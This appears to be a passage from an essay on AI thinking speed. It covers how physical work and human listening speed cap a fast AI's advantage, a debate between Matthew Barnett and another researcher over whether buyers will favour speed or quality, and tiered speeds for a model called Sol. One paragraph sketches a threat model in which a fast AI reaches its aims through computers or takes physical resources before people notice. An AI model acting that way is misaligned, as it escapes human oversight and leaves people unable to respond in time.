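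The essay is more optimistic about software minds, because most of the room's drawbacks apply only to humans. An AI outside the room could also direct many machines and examine each result as it arrived. It might then need fewer physical trials, just as an agent that reasons longer may need fewer tests. But it couldn't make a cell culture grow or a lorry drive a thousand times as fast.

Persuasion is also limited by how fast people can listen. Listeners follow speech well at up to about 275 words per minute, or 6 tokens per second, so a model that generates 750 tokens per second can't deliver its argument to one person any faster than a much slower model can. It can use the spare time to plan its next reply. Reaching a million people at once depends more on the number of copies running than on the speed of each copy.

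An AI with a large speed advantage would therefore be most dangerous if it could achieve its aims through computers alone, or gain control of physical resources before people noticed. If it had to build those resources first, people would have weeks or months to respond, provided they recognized what was happening.

### Whether people will choose speed or quality

Developers may not use all the speed available to them. Matthew Barnett, who studies the economics of AI, predicted in an online exchange with another researcher that buyers would often give up speed for quality. He noted that people often preferred GPT-4 to the faster GPT-3.5 because its answers were better. For work such as running a company, Barnett expected buyers to favour larger, more capable models until these were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought AI might even be slower than people for some very important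 decisions.

The other researcher doubted that this would last once AI drove very rapid growth. If the economy doubled in size every few weeks, companies would have to design and build physical structures extremely fast, and models that thought at a human pace would hold them back. Barnett replied that physical limits could favour either side. Buyers would accept the delay if size made models much more useful, or lower quality if speed did. He offered his range as a speculative guess.

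The evidence since then supports parts of both views. Reasoning models have succeeded even though they make users wait, as Barnett would expect, but customers also pay extra for faster versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. On Steinhardt's scale, Ultrafast runs at 89 times human speed, near the top of Barnett's range, so both could be right about the systems of 2026. They disagree about whether buyers will want models a thousand or ten thousand times as fast as people.

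Buyers can also use the extra speed to let the model reason longer in the same amount of time. In one minute, Sol can write about 3,200 tokens at the speed implied for Standard and 45,000 on Ultrafast. If longer reasoning improves the answer, someone who needs the best possible decision within a minute has good reason to pay for Ultrafast.
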